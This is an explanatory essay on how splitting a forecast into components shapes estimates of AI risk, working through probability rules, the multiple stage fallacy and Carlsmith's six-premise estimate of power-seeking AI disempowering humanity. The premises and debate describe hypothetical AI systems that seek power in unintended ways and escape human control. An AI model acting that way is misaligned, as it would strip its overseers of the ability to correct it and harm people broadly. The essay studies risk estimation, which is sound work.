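# How the choice of decomposition shapes forecasts of AI risk

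## What decomposing a forecast means, and why it should not change the answer

Decomposing a forecast means splitting a question into smaller ones, called components, answering those, and combining the answers to answer the original question. For example, someone forecasting whether a company will go bankrupt may ask about its revenue and the state of the wider market. That example comes from the instructions to language models in *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (2026), which describe a good decomposition as a set of independent or nearly independent factual components that together determine the answer.

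People who forecast the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) rely on decomposition because they have no past catastrophes caused by advanced AI to count, the way a car insurer counts last year's accidents. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos et al., 2025) lists the lack of historical data among the main sources of uncertainty about AI. Predicting artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people, is a related problem. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt et al., 2026), from the research organisation RAND, points out that AGI has no precedent, so historical analogies help little, and that experts have no record of predicting it by which to judge them.

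There may be past data on the parts of such a question even when there is none on the question as a whole. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) estimate the damage from AI-assisted cyberattacks using the number of attackers, how often each one tries, how likely each step of an attack is to succeed, and how much a successful attack costs. For several of these, they can start from the frequency of attacks made without AI and then ask experts how much AI would change it. Decomposing a forecast also lets readers see which parts of it they disagree with.

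The same question can be split in many ways. Murray and colleagues follow an attack step by step, but they also cite a proposal by Wisakanto and colleagues that uses only three factors: the probability that a dangerous capability exists, that someone misuses it if it exists, and that harm follows if someone does. Automated forecasting systems also leave the choice of split open. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026), an AI agent is given a question and asked to write one to five useful subquestions of its own choosing. Other agents, which are not given the original question, then forecast the subquestions.

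### The rules for combining components

Most components are conditional probabilities. The conditional probability of B given A is the probability of B on the assumption that A is true. The chain rule uses such probabilities to work out how likely several things are to happen together:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

Suppose a traveller has to change planes. The traveller makes the connection only if the first flight lands on time (80%), they get through border control quickly enough (90%, given a punctual landing), and they reach the gate before it closes (75%, given both earlier steps). The chance of making the connection is 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.75, or 54%. This is a conjunctive breakdown, meaning the outcome happens only if every listed step happens, so the forecaster multiplies the probabilities.

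The word "given" matters in that calculation. Perhaps only 75% of travellers clear the border in time across all days, including those when the plane lands late and leaves no time for the queue. A forecaster who uses that figure as the second probability counts the late landings twice and gets 45%.

In a disjunctive breakdown, any one of the listed routes is enough. The same traveller can reach the city centre by train or by taxi. If trains run on 90% of days and a taxi is independently available on 50%, the probability of getting there is 1 − 0.1 × 0.5, or 95%. If the snow that stops trains also keeps most taxis off the road, so that a taxi is available on only 20% of days without trains, the probability falls to 1 − 0.1 × 0.8, or 92%. Murray and colleagues build their cyberattack models from the same two operations. An attacker can enter a system by deceiving an employee or by exploiting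 a software flaw, but must both enter the system and install malicious code to cause the harm.

The law of total probability covers the remaining common case, where a forecaster sorts the possibilities into cases that exclude each other and leave nothing out:

P(C) = P(A) × P(C given A) + P(not A) × P(C given not A)

With more than two cases there are more terms, one for each.

### One event, two decompositions

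Take an open-air concert that the organisers may cancel. Imagine 100 such evenings, divided by the weather and by the health of the singer.

| Situation | Evenings | Cancellations |
|---|---|---|
| Storm, singer ill | 2 | 2 |
| Storm, singer well | 18 | 9 |
| No storm, singer ill | 8 | 4 |
| No storm, singer well | 72 | 0 |

One forecaster splits the question by weather. Storms come on 20 evenings in 100. The organisers cancel on 11 of those 20 (55%) and on 4 of the other 80 (5%). The total probability of cancellation is 0.2 × 0.55 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.15.

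A second forecaster splits the probability of cancellation by whether the singer is ill. The singer is ill on 10 of the 100 evenings, and the organisers cancel on 6 of those (60%) and on 9 of the other 90 (10%). The probability of cancellation is 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.15.

None of the components match, but the answers agree because both forecasters are adding up the same fifteen cancellations. The order of steps in a conjunctive breakdown makes no difference either. Consider the chance that a storm comes, the singer is well and the organisers cancel. In that order, the factors are 0.2, 0.9 and 0.5. If the order is singer, cancellation, storm, they are 0.9, 0.1 and 1, since every cancellation with a healthy singer falls on a stormy night. Both products are 0.09. A refinement, which splits one component into smaller ones, also leaves the answer unchanged. Splitting the stormy evenings by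 whether the singer is ill or well gives 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.5, which is the 55% that the first forecaster started with.

Probabilities that obey these rules are coherent. If a forecaster's probabilities are coherent, every complete decomposition gives the same total, so the choice between them is a matter of convenience. That total can still be wrong. A forecaster's probabilities about storms can be coherent but badly inaccurate, and every complete decomposition will then give the same bad answer.

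### Where a difference can enter

Forecasters of AI risk have no table of a hundred past cases to read from. They come up with a number for each component when asked, and the numbers they give under one decomposition may not be consistent with those they would have given under another. So if the choice of decomposition changes a forecast, the change must come from the numbers people supply, the routes they leave out, or the past cases they consult.

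People's forecasts probably depend on how the question is asked. Sarma and colleagues report that different framings of a question about AI timelines can move survey estimates by ten to fifteen years, even when the definition of the target stays the same. They also report that in a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines that match or beat people at their work was 2047, while the median for the full automation of labour was 2116, a gap of 69 years. The smaller figure is better evidence of a framing effect, because full automation also requires businesses to put the machines to use, so some of the 69 years may reflect a real difference between the two events. Psychologists have studied a related tendency, partition dependence, in which the probabilities people give shift with how the possibilities are divided into categories.

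Splitting a forecast can also introduce errors. Murray and colleagues warn that experts who estimate narrow components may each picture a different mechanism, so the combined figure describes no scenario that could occur. By contrast, an expert asked only whether a state-backed attacker will break in can draw on a general sense of how often such attackers do.

Omitted routes are easier to see. A forecaster who splits by weather but thinks only of storms gets 11% instead of 15%, because four cancellations happen on dry evenings. Engineers often guard against this with a "leak" term, an allowance for causes that the model does not list. Murray and colleagues set theirs to zero for simplicity, and they do not claim to have listed every path. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) multiplied the probabilities of six premises to estimate the chance of catastrophe. He likewise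 called the product a lower bound, since a catastrophe of the same kind could happen without all six being true. Anyone who quotes such a product as the total risk is assuming, usually without saying so, that the unlisted routes add nothing.

The third opening is the choice of precedents, meaning the past cases or records that the forecaster treats as evidence about a component. Murray and colleagues combined types of attacker, target and method of attack into 560 possible scenarios, far too many to model. They shortened the list partly by asking which kinds of attack had been common. They acknowledge that this favours familiar scenarios over new ones, such as an AI agent attacking self-driving cars, but argue that new kinds of attack are probably a small share of the risk over the next twelve months. That is a fair defence for a one-year forecast, but it gets weaker as the horizon lengthens.

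### Hidden degrees of freedom

A hidden degree of freedom is an unreported choice that affects a result and that the analyst could reasonably have made differently. The idea comes from statistics. In *False-Positive Psychology*, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) used the term "researcher degrees of freedom" for the many decisions scientists make while collecting and analysing data, such as when to stop recruiting participants, which measurements to report and which observations to throw out. In roughly thirty articles on reaction times, they found that researchers discarded responses as "too slow" at cut-offs ranging from 1,000 to 5,000 milliseconds. No single cut-off was wrong, so a researcher could justify almost any of them.

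To show how much such choices matter, Simmons and colleagues simulated experiments with no real effect. By the usual standard, a test should report an effect in only 5% of such experiments. A researcher who can choose among two outcome measures and their average will find an effect in 9.5% of them. If the researcher can also recruit a few more participants when the first result disappoints, choose whether to adjust for gender, and drop one of three experimental conditions, the rate rises to about 61%. Simmons and colleagues also ran a real experiment with twenty students and used legitimate statistics to get a significant result that listening to the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" made people nearly a year and a half younger.

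None of this requires dishonesty. Simmons and colleagues attribute the practice to ambiguity about the right decision combined with a wish for a positive result, and they cite a large body of work on how readily people settle ambiguous matters in their own favour. Gelman and Loken (2013) argue in *The garden of forking paths* that even a researcher who runs only one analysis can have the problem, if different data would have led to a different analysis. Their example is a study of whether Democrats and Republicans perform differently on a mathematics test depending on whether its questions concern health care or the military. If the pattern appears only among men, the researcher can explain that men are more ideological, and if it appears only among women, the researcher can explain that women are more sensitive to context. In either case the researcher has run one test, has a sensible explanation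 for the result, and can truthfully deny having tried several analyses to find it.

A forecaster's existing sense of how worried to be about AI can affect which decomposition seems natural. This can happen even if the forecaster doesn't try several lists of components and keep the one with the most agreeable total. Readers see the arithmetic, which may be faultless, but not the other lists the forecaster might have written.

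Two complete decompositions of one event must give the same total if their numbers are consistent, whereas two reasonable statistical tests can give different results on the same data without either being mistaken. A forecaster who tries two decompositions and gets different totals therefore knows that at least one number needs correcting, but not which one.

### The reference class problem

Even a forecaster with no preferred answer has to decide which past cases to count. The set of cases used for an estimate is called the reference class, and any one case belongs to many such classes. A fifty-year-old man who smokes and runs marathons belongs to the classes of smokers, runners and men his age, and each has its own death rate. In the twentieth century, the philosopher Hans Reichenbach described the difficulty of choosing between such classes, now called the reference class problem. He advised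 using the narrowest class with reliable statistics, but a case can fall into several narrow classes at once, and the narrowest often have too few members to be informative. Alan Hájek argued in 2007 that the problem reaches well beyond those who define probability as a frequency, so treating a probability as a person's degree of belief about this one man does not avoid it. Devanesan (2023), in *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case*, makes a similar point in reply to a proposal about medical evidence. A doctor who calls the number a degree of belief must still decide which objective considerations should shape it.

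Splitting a question into steps means choosing a reference class for each step. Suppose an outcome requires three steps, and each step has three defensible reference classes, which give probabilities of 30%, 50% and 70%. There are then 27 ways to combine the estimates, and the products range from about 3% to about 34%. A different set of steps would have its own candidate classes, including some that a forecaster using the first set would have had no reason to consider.

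This raises two questions for forecasts of AI risk. First, how can a decomposition in practice reflect a conclusion the forecaster already held, and how large is the effect? Second, can any criterion show that one decomposition is better than the others, given that the rules of probability apply equally to all complete ones?

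## How the number of steps and their direction move the result

Carlsmith's 2021 report is useful for studying how a decomposition affects a forecast because he assigned a probability to every component and then rewrote the argument in three other forms. Critics have since argued about whether the format produced his estimate.

The report estimates the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2070 in which people permanently lose power to AI systems they can no longer control. An existential catastrophe is an event that drastically reduces how good humanity's future could be. The AI systems outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or persuasion. They also make and carry out plans, and they understand reasonably well what having power over people would let them do. Carlsmith calls them APS systems, for advanced, planning and strategically aware.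 The table gives his six premises, each conditional on all those above it.

| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Building APS systems becomes possible and affordable by 2070 | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
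| Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and cause over $1 trillion in damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith explains each number but treats them all as uncertain. He leaves a 20% chance that strong incentives will be absent, mainly because collections of specialised tools might do the work that seems to need a planning agent. He puts only 40% on the fifth premise because a trillion dollars of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, is still far from the loss of all human power. When he tried low-end and high-end values for the premises, the product ranged from about 1% to about 40%. His central estimate moved between 1% and 10% with his mood. In May 2022 he reported that his estimate had risen to more than 10%, but he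 gave no new numbers for the premises, so readers could not see which of the six he had changed his mind about.

### Long lists, short lists and positive wording

Carlsmith concedes that a format like this can distort the answer. People may struggle to imagine that the earlier premises are true, and so underestimate how closely the later ones are connected to them. They may also be reluctant to give any premise a very high probability, so that every extra premise lowers the overall probability. He would add a percentage point or two to the overall probability to allow for catastrophes that the six premises don't cover.

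Carlsmith points out that an argument with very few premises, or a direct guess at the conclusion, can also mislead, because it can hide how many things all have to happen. Suppose a writer guesses that her book has a 75% chance of being in the shops by Christmas. She then remembers that she has to finish it on time, her editor has to accept it without major changes, and the printer has to have a free slot. If she gives each step an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones happen, the product is 51%. The estimate from the longer list may well be more accurate here. As Carlsmith says, a bias in one method does not show that another method is better, and some outcomes do depend on many conditions.

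As a partial check, he wrote a version with only three premises: that APS systems become possible (65%), that systems that are safe in practice are much harder to build than dangerous ones that look attractive (35%), and that deployed dangerous systems disempower humanity on a catastrophic scale (20%). The second figure is 35% rather than 40% because this version does not assume strong incentives, without which he expects fewer dangerous systems to look worth deploying. The product is 4.6%, which he rounds to 5%.

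He also worded both versions positively, as lists of ways to avoid the catastrophe. The shorter list has three: APS systems turn out not to be possible (35%); if they are possible, safe ones turn out not to be much harder to build (65%); and if safe ones are much harder to build, the dangerous ones do not disempower humanity (80%). The longer list has six, at 35%, 20%, 60%, 35%, 60% and 5%. Each figure is 100% minus its counterpart in the negative version, so both lists give about a 95% chance of avoiding the catastrophe.

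The agreement between the four versions is weak evidence that the format had no effect. Carlsmith says he tried to make his numbers consistent and had grown used to thinking in terms of the six premises. Someone who already has 5% in mind can easily find three numbers that multiply to it. The three-premise version covers every scenario in the six-premise version, plus some in which the incentives are weak, so its product should be at least as high, but before rounding it is 4.6%, against 5.1% for the six-premise version. That gap is trivial for numbers this rough, but it suggests Carlsmith matched the versions by eye. A better test would give each version to a separate group of people.

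### The multiple stage fallacy

In a 2016 Facebook post, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky described what he called the multiple stage fallacy, in which someone lists several stages on the way to an outcome, gives each a probability, multiplies them, and ends up with a small number. His main example was an August 2015 forecast by Nate Silver, of the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight, who wrote that Donald Trump would have to get through six stages to win the Republican nomination for president. *Multiple stage fallacy*, a reference entry on the Alignment Forum website, lists them as a free-for-all, heightened scrutiny, the early votes in Iowa and New Hampshire, the winnowing of the field, the accumulation of delegates, and an endgame. Silver gave Trump at best a 50% chance at each stage, and multiplying the six gives at most 0.5⁶, or a little under 2%.

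By late March 2016 Trump had passed the first four stages, and betting markets put his chance of the nomination at about 75%. Silver had given him a 50% chance at each of the two remaining stages, which implied 25%. A low forecast in August 2015 may have been reasonable, since Trump's success surprised many people. The clearer mistake was not allowing for the early results in the estimates for the later stages, since a candidate who has beaten the field in the early votes is probably stronger than he looked the summer before.

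Yudkowsky blames several habits for such errors. Forecasters forget to make each probability conditional on the earlier stages. Even those who remember tend to adjust too little, because an imagined surprise changes people's minds less than a real one. Forecasters also overlook other routes to the same outcome, although Yudkowsky does not think this mattered much in Silver's case. People also prefer probabilities near the middle of the scale, so a long enough list of stages can make anything look unlikely. This gives a sceptic who wants a low answer a reason to keep adding stages.

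He thinks people who have read about overconfidence are especially vulnerable. The market price in March implied roughly a 90% chance that Trump would collect enough delegates and an 80% chance that he would then win at the convention. Without the market, a forecaster who gave those numbers would have sounded reckless to anyone who knew how often "90% certain" predictions fail.

Silver later accepted part of the criticism. Business Insider's *NATE SILVER* (2016) reports his view that the early forecasts were overconfident, and that most of the problem may have been that he made educated guesses instead of building a statistical model. *We didn't just get unlucky* (2016), a thread on the discussion site MetaFilter, quotes him as writing that 2% or 5% had been too low but that 10% or 15% would have been entirely appropriate. Six equal stages multiply to 10% if each has a probability of 68%,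 and to 15% if each has 73%. So by Silver's account, an error of only about twenty percentage points at each stage was enough to make the forecast too low by a factor of five or more, and that error would have been hard to notice at any single stage. According to New America's *Democracy's Revenge*, Silver had moved by September 2015 to about 5%, which corresponds to 61% per stage.

Silver's forecast is only one case, and nobody knows what he would have said if asked for a single number. Yudkowsky's other example, Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics works, has the same weakness, and Kaufman disputes the criticism. Kaufman had multiplied the probabilities of a long list of things that all had to go right for people frozen at death to be revived one day. He replied in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* that these probabilities had been conditional all along, as a footnote explained.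 He had also looked for other routes to revival and found none likely enough to matter. He said he was not a motivated sceptic, since he wanted cryonics to work and, before building the model, had set a threshold above which he would have signed up.

Kaufman admits to one fault of the kind Yudkowsky describes. His first version had so many categories of "other" problems that together they gave a 75% chance of failure, which he later corrected. But he considers the method good in general, because it makes people think through the steps and helps them avoid over-optimistic plans. Businesses routinely use it to estimate what share of potential customers will buy, by multiplying the share who go on from each step to the next, and Kaufman says this works much better than guessing the overall rate. The comparison only partly supports his case, because people who forecast AI catastrophe or cryonics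 don't have the counts of completed steps that a business usually has.

### How moderate numbers pull the total

Soares (2021), in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, turned this criticism on Carlsmith's report. Nate Soares, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks that catastrophe is far more likely than Carlsmith does, and he suspects the format of pulling the estimate down. He imagines a forecaster who wants to seem reasonably uncertain and so gives every step a probability of about one half. With n steps the product is

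(1/2) × (1/2) × … × (1/2) = 1/2ⁿ

Assigning 50% to every step gives 12.5% for three steps and 1.6% for six, whatever the question is about. Carlsmith's 5% is close to the geometric mean of the two (the square root of their product), which is 4.4%. Soares worries that the numbers in Carlsmith's report come mostly from the format.

The coincidence proves little by itself, since a forecaster with good reasons for every number could also arrive at 5%. It is more useful to work backward from the correct total to the average probability the steps must have. With n steps, this geometric average is the nth root of the total.

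| Correct total | 3 steps | 6 steps | 12 steps | 24 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 37% | 61% | 78% | 88% |
| 50% | 79% | 89% | 94% | 97% |
| 90% | 96.5% | 98.3% | 99.1% | 99.6% |

Adding steps does not lower the forecast if the forecaster raises the probability of each step as the list gets longer, as the table requires. The forecast can come out too low when the forecaster is unwilling to go high enough. Someone who never gives a single step more than 80% cannot give an outcome with ten steps more than 11%, even if it is practically certain. The table also shows why the effect is worse for likely outcomes. With six steps, the probabilities need to average only 61% to reach a correct answer of 5%, but about 98% to reach a correct answer of 90%, and most people would hesitate to give numbers that high.

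In a disjunctive breakdown, where any one of n routes is enough, moderate probabilities pull the total upwards. If the forecaster gives each route a probability of one half, assuming the earlier ones have failed, then all of them fail with probability 1/2ⁿ and the outcome has probability 1 − 1/2ⁿ. That is 87.5% for three routes and 98.4% for six. This is why Carlsmith's positive wording does not reassure Soares. It lists several ways to avoid catastrophe, any one of which is enough, so moderate probabilities make survival look likely, just as they make catastrophe look unlikely when it requires every step in a list. Carlsmith replied that he meant the positive versions to address a different bias, in which people think it virtuous to be sceptical and so give low probabilities to any claim they are shown.

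*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy*, by the pseudonymous writer TFD, describes how listing many ways for something to happen can make its estimated probability too high. If someone lists ten mutually exclusive ways for a disaster to happen and gives each 5%, the total is 50%. If the right figure for each is 2%, the total should be 20%, yet both 5% and 2% sound like modest guesses. TFD has rarely seen anyone do this sum explicitly. More often, people just say that the case for something is disjunctive and leave the listener to assume that the total must be high. This error is harder to correct than one in Carlsmith's estimate would be, because there are no numbers to check.

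Soares also tried both versions himself. On the three-premise version he gave 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. He correctly guessed that the six-premise version would give him a lower total. There he gave 85%, 100%, 90%, 95%, 95% and 100%, which multiply to 69%. He thinks both totals are too low, partly because he expects that he also failed to raise the later numbers enough.

Soares's answers show two effects. In the short version he gives 95% to the single premise that dangerous systems, once deployed, cause a catastrophe. In the long version he splits that premise into three and gives them 95%, 95% and 100%, which multiply to 90%. This alone would lower his total from 77% to 73%. The rest of the fall comes from a premise he did not split, about the difficulty of building safe systems. He gave it 95% in the short version and 90% in the long one, even though he was certain of the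 premise about incentives that the long version adds before it, and so had nothing new to assume. These were quick guesses by one person who expected the result, so they illustrate the effect but don't measure it. His total fell by eight percentage points, which is small compared with the gap between his 77% and Carlsmith's 5%.

Carlsmith denies that he added unnecessary steps to the argument. He thinks it needs at least two, since AI has to arrive and people have to die or lose power as a result, and that three is close to the minimum. In his view, some arguments really are more conjunctive than others, and forecasters should find a list of steps that reflects this.

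### Which side needs everything to go right

Soares also objects to the direction of Carlsmith's argument, which lists things that must all happen for catastrophe to occur and so makes survival the default if any one of them fails. One could equally list things that must all happen for humanity to survive. In Soares's example, survival until 2070 requires at least twenty years to prepare, a technical problem that turns out to be fairly easy, and a research community that takes the problem seriously and handles it competently. A forecaster trying to be suitably uncertain might give these 50%, 75% and 60%, which multiply to a 22.5% chance of survival and so apparently a 77.5% chance of catastrophe. These are not Soares's own figures. He argues that the same cautious habits produce a low or high risk estimate depending on "which side gets the conjunctions".

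He therefore does not think a shorter list, or the same list worded positively, is an adequate check. He recommends writing one conjunctive case for catastrophe and another for survival, then trying to reconcile them.

Carlsmith's reply is that survival does not strictly need all three conditions. Humanity might survive even if powerful AI came within twenty years, and a research community that was not especially competent might still solve an easy version of the problem. The law of total probability shows how much depends on this. Let s be the probability of survival if at least one of the three conditions fails. Then

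P(survival) = 0.225 + 0.775 × s

If s is zero, the risk of catastrophe is 77.5%. If s is 35%, the risk is about 50%. A forecaster who accepts the three figures but puts the risk at 5% must think s is about 94%, which means that the conditions help but humanity would very probably manage without them. Most of the disagreement would be about s, which the list of conditions and its three numbers don't specify.

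The same formula shows that the two products need not conflict. Carlsmith's 5% is only a minimum probability of catastrophe, and the 22.5% is a minimum probability of survival, so someone could accept every number in both lists and put the risk anywhere between 5% and 77.5%.

Carlsmith argues that his minimum is fairly close to the total risk. Almost any scenario in which AI takes power from humanity includes a trillion dollars of damage, the loss of human power and a catastrophe, so those premises exclude very little. He thinks his list is most likely to miss scenarios in which the incentives are weak, or in which safe systems are easy to build but people fail to build them anyway. He does not believe these make up close to half of the risk. If he is right, the total is less than twice his minimum, or below about 10% on his 2021 numbers. Soares adds accidental deployment of systems that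 nobody found attractive, and strange violations of individual conditions. But most of his own 77% estimate comes from the higher probabilities he gives Carlsmith's premises, so omitted scenarios are not the main source of his disagreement.

Another reviewer of Carlsmith's report objected that it frames the task as avoiding a catastrophe, when people should ask how likely humanity is to reach a position in which catastrophe stays very unlikely. The reviewer compared this to a strategy board game, in which a good player plans for positions that are likely to win. The framing might matter partly because there are multiple developers. A reader of Carlsmith's premises may picture one AI system and ask whether it would seize power, but lasting safety requires that no developer ever deploys a system that would. If ten developers each had an independent 95% chance of never deploying such a system,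 the chance that all ten would succeed would be about 60%, rather than the 95% that a reader picturing one developer might give.

Carlsmith agreed that it matters whether the world reaches a state in which nobody deploys such a system. But he thought that asking about winning more broadly would bring in too much else, including people's misuse of safe AI, mediocre futures without any obvious disaster, and risks unrelated to AI. The reviewer granted that those topics lay outside the project but still wanted to know which states would be stable enough to prevent an obvious catastrophe. That narrower request seems fair, because the forecaster would still estimate the same event and would only have to add what must be true for it not to happen.

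### When one step is evidence about the next

The number of steps and their direction would both matter less if forecasters properly conditioned each step on the earlier ones, but this is difficult when the steps share a cause. In an extreme case, a jar contains sweets that are all red, all green or all blue, with equal probability. The chance that a hundred sweets drawn from it are all blue is one in three, because if the first is blue, the rest must be too. Multiplying one third by itself a hundred times ignores this and gives a probability that is far too low.

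A milder example is closer to the AI case. Suppose an outcome requires six steps, and institutions are equally likely to be careless or careful. Each step has a probability of 0.9 if they are careless and 0.3 if they are careful, and in either case the steps are independent. Averaged over both cases, each step has a probability of 0.6, so a forecaster who considers the steps one at a time will write 60% six times and get 0.6⁶, or 4.7%.

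The right calculation works out the answer for each kind of world and then averages:

0.5 × 0.9⁶ + 0.5 × 0.3⁶ = 0.5 × 0.5314 + 0.5 × 0.0007 = 0.266

The true probability is 26.6%, more than five times as high. Multiplying conditional probabilities gives the same answer. The first step happens in 60% of worlds, and institutions are careless in three-quarters of those. Given the first step, the second therefore has a probability of 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.3, or 75%. The same method gives conditional probabilities of 60%, 75%, 84%, 88%, 89% and 90% for the six steps. Once the first five steps have happened, the forecaster can be almost sure that institutions are careless, so 60% is thirty points too low for the sixth.

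If each step is instead a chance to avert the outcome, treating the steps as independent gives a 95.3% probability that at least one of six will succeed, when the true figure is 73.4%. So people who count many safeguards can be overconfident for the same reason as people who count many obstacles. A shared cause also limits how far extra steps can lower the total. If every step towards the outcome were certain in careless worlds, the total could never fall below 50%, the chance of living in such a world.

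Soares thinks something like this applies to Carlsmith's premises. He argues that if the future matches the first one or two stages of a list written in advance, some underlying force has probably caused the match and will drive the later stages too. Carlsmith agreed with the general point and suggested that the common factor might be a rapid rise in AI capabilities, general incompetence in how civilisation handles the problem, or Yudkowsky's views being broadly right. He also told Soares he was thinking of revising the fifth premise, because if AI has already done a trillion dollars of damage, humanity may be likely to lose power altogether. Doubling that premise's probability from 40% to 80% would raise the product of his 2021 probabilities to about 10%.

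Carlsmith does not think all the premises are closely linked. The difficulty of building safe AI seems to him to have little to do with when powerful AI arrives or how well institutions respond. Still, learning that one such premise is true can make a forecaster more confident in another. Someone who doubts Yudkowsky's whole picture of AI, and then sees one surprising part of it come true, has reason to take the other parts more seriously, even if neither part causes the other. The right size for this adjustment is hard to determine, and Carlsmith and Soares did not agree on a figure.

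*Multiple stages of fallacy* (2023), a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that poor conditioning of this sort is a bigger problem than omitted routes, and that multiplying stages gives answers that are systematically too low. Its author is about 75% confident of this, but had not seen good evidence that such forecasts are too low in practice. The invented worlds above have the same limitation, since they show that correlation can multiply an answer by five but not whether Carlsmith already allowed for enough of it in his numbers.

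### The same device in a pessimist's hands

A long list can also serve someone who wants to show that disaster is likely. In a fictional dialogue on LessWrong, a character who thinks advanced AI will almost certainly kill everyone argues with one who doubts it. The pessimist argues that perhaps two dozen things change at once when AI systems become stronger than people. Because engineers can no longer correct a system that misbehaves, the pessimist says, their solutions to all two dozen problems have to work the first time, and people don't manage that in real life.

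The doubter asks whether this is the multiple stage fallacy again. Suppose the real chance of success is 90%, and someone splits success into 24 conditions that must all hold. A listener who gives each condition 95% and treats them as independent will put the chance of success at 0.95²⁴, or 29%. To reach 90%, the listener would have to give each condition about 99.6%, and few people would be willing to go that high when the subject is the survival of humanity.

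The doubter draws a comparison with AI systems that generate pictures. Before they existed, one could have argued that such a system must learn what hands look like, what birds look like and which colours go together, and that nobody could solve all these problems at once. Engineers built the systems anyway, because the problems were not independent and the same training helped with many of them. A reader of the dialogue objected that the comparison is unfair. Early image generators made bizarre pictures, and their makers improved them over many attempts, which was easy because a bad picture does no great harm. The pessimist's argument is about a situation that allows no second attempt. This objection answers the comparison, but the chance that all 24 solutions work still depends on how closely they are connected, whether people get one attempt or many.

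Another reader replied that multiplying the probabilities is valid, since it only applies the chain rule. This reader considered the name "multiple stage fallacy" misleading because it encourages people to dismiss an argument for having many stages. In their view, the faults are treating a step as necessary when the outcome could happen without it, and failing to properly imagine a world in which the earlier steps have already happened. A critic should therefore be able to identify the optional step, or the conditional probability that is too low, and explain why.

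The same reader added that earlier successes do not always make later ones more likely. Suppose an AI developer notices and fixes three problems, one after another. This record suggests that the developer will deal with a fourth in the same way, after it has appeared, which is no help if the fourth is fatal. A developer who had prevented the first three from appearing should get a higher probability of solving the fourth. A list that records only whether each problem was solved would show the same three successes for both developers.

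## What experiments show about splitting a question

Carlsmith and Soares each answered more than one version of the same argument, so each already knew his first set of numbers when he gave the second. Psychologists avoid this problem by giving different versions of a question to separate groups of people and comparing the answers. They have run such experiments since the 1970s, mostly with questions about cars, weather and share prices.

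### Branches missing from a list

A fault tree is a diagram that engineers use to sort the possible causes of a system's failure into branches. In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) showed people a tree of reasons why a car might not start. It had six named branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition, other engine problems, and mischief or vandalism) and a seventh for "all other problems".

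People who saw the whole tree put about 8% of failures in the seventh branch, "all other problems". Another group saw a tree without the branches for the starting system, the ignition and mischief. The first group had assigned 39% of failures to those three branches, so the second group should have put about 47% in "all other problems". They put 14% there and gave most of the missing 39% to the branches they could see. The battery's share, for example, was 26% in the first group and 43% in the second.

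Experienced mechanics did better, but their figure for "all other problems" still rose only about half as much as it should have. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* also reports that knowledgeable people were less biased than others but still didn't adjust fully. *Probability Judgment in Medicine* (Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues, 1995) reports incomplete adjustment among doctors who read about a patient with abdominal pain. Doctors who saw two named diagnoses gave "none of the above" an average probability of 50%. Doctors whose list named three more diagnoses gave those three and "none of the above" a total of 69%, although together these covered the same possibilities as "none of the above" on the shorter list.

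Some of this may be reasonable, since a person who receives a list from a researcher may assume that it includes the main causes. A forecaster who wrote the list can't rely on that reasoning. Carlsmith would add only a percentage point or two for catastrophes outside his six premises. These experiments suggest that people usually make such allowances too small, but they can't show whether he did.

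### Support theory

Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, proposed a general explanation. In their theory, people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, and two descriptions of one event can get different probabilities. Each description has some amount of support, meaning the strength of the evidence that a person finds for it. The judged probability that A is true rather than B is

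P(A rather than B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

where s stands for support. The theory's main assumption concerns what happens when someone unpacks A, which means replacing it with a list of the things it includes, A₁ and A₂:

s(A) ≤ s(A₁) + s(A₂)

Listing the parts can remind people of possibilities they had overlooked, or make those possibilities more vivid. Suppose "the delay was the airline's fault" and "the delay was someone else's fault" each have a support of 3, so a passenger gives each 50%. If the airline's side is unpacked into "a crew shortage" and "a mechanical fault", with a support of 2 each, its probability rises to 4/7, or 57%. Unpacking the other side in the same way instead would lower the airline's share to 3/7, or 43%.

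Tversky and Koehler tested this by asking Stanford students how likely Americans were to die of various causes. On average, students gave "natural causes" a probability of 58%. When they judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, the averages were 22%, 18% and 33%, which add up to 73%. The probability given to unnatural causes rose from 32% to 53% when they were split into accidents, homicide and other unnatural causes. The effect was weaker when students estimated how many people out of a given number died of each cause, instead of the probability that one person did.

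Natural causes account for more than 90% of American deaths. Unpacking therefore made the students' judgements more accurate for natural causes and less accurate for unnatural ones. The theory predicts which way a judgement will move, but not whether it will become more accurate.

Unpacking can also lower the probability people assign to an event. In *Typical Versus Atypical Unpacking and Superadditive Probability Judgment*, Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues (2004) found that people thought a death from "pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis or any other disease" less likely than a death from "disease", although the two mean the same. Those examples are uncommon causes of death and apparently drew attention away from the common ones. Common examples, such as heart disease and cancer, did not have this effect. Illustrating "AI catastrophe" with a few far-fetched stories may similarly lead people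 to give a lower probability than they would if given no examples.

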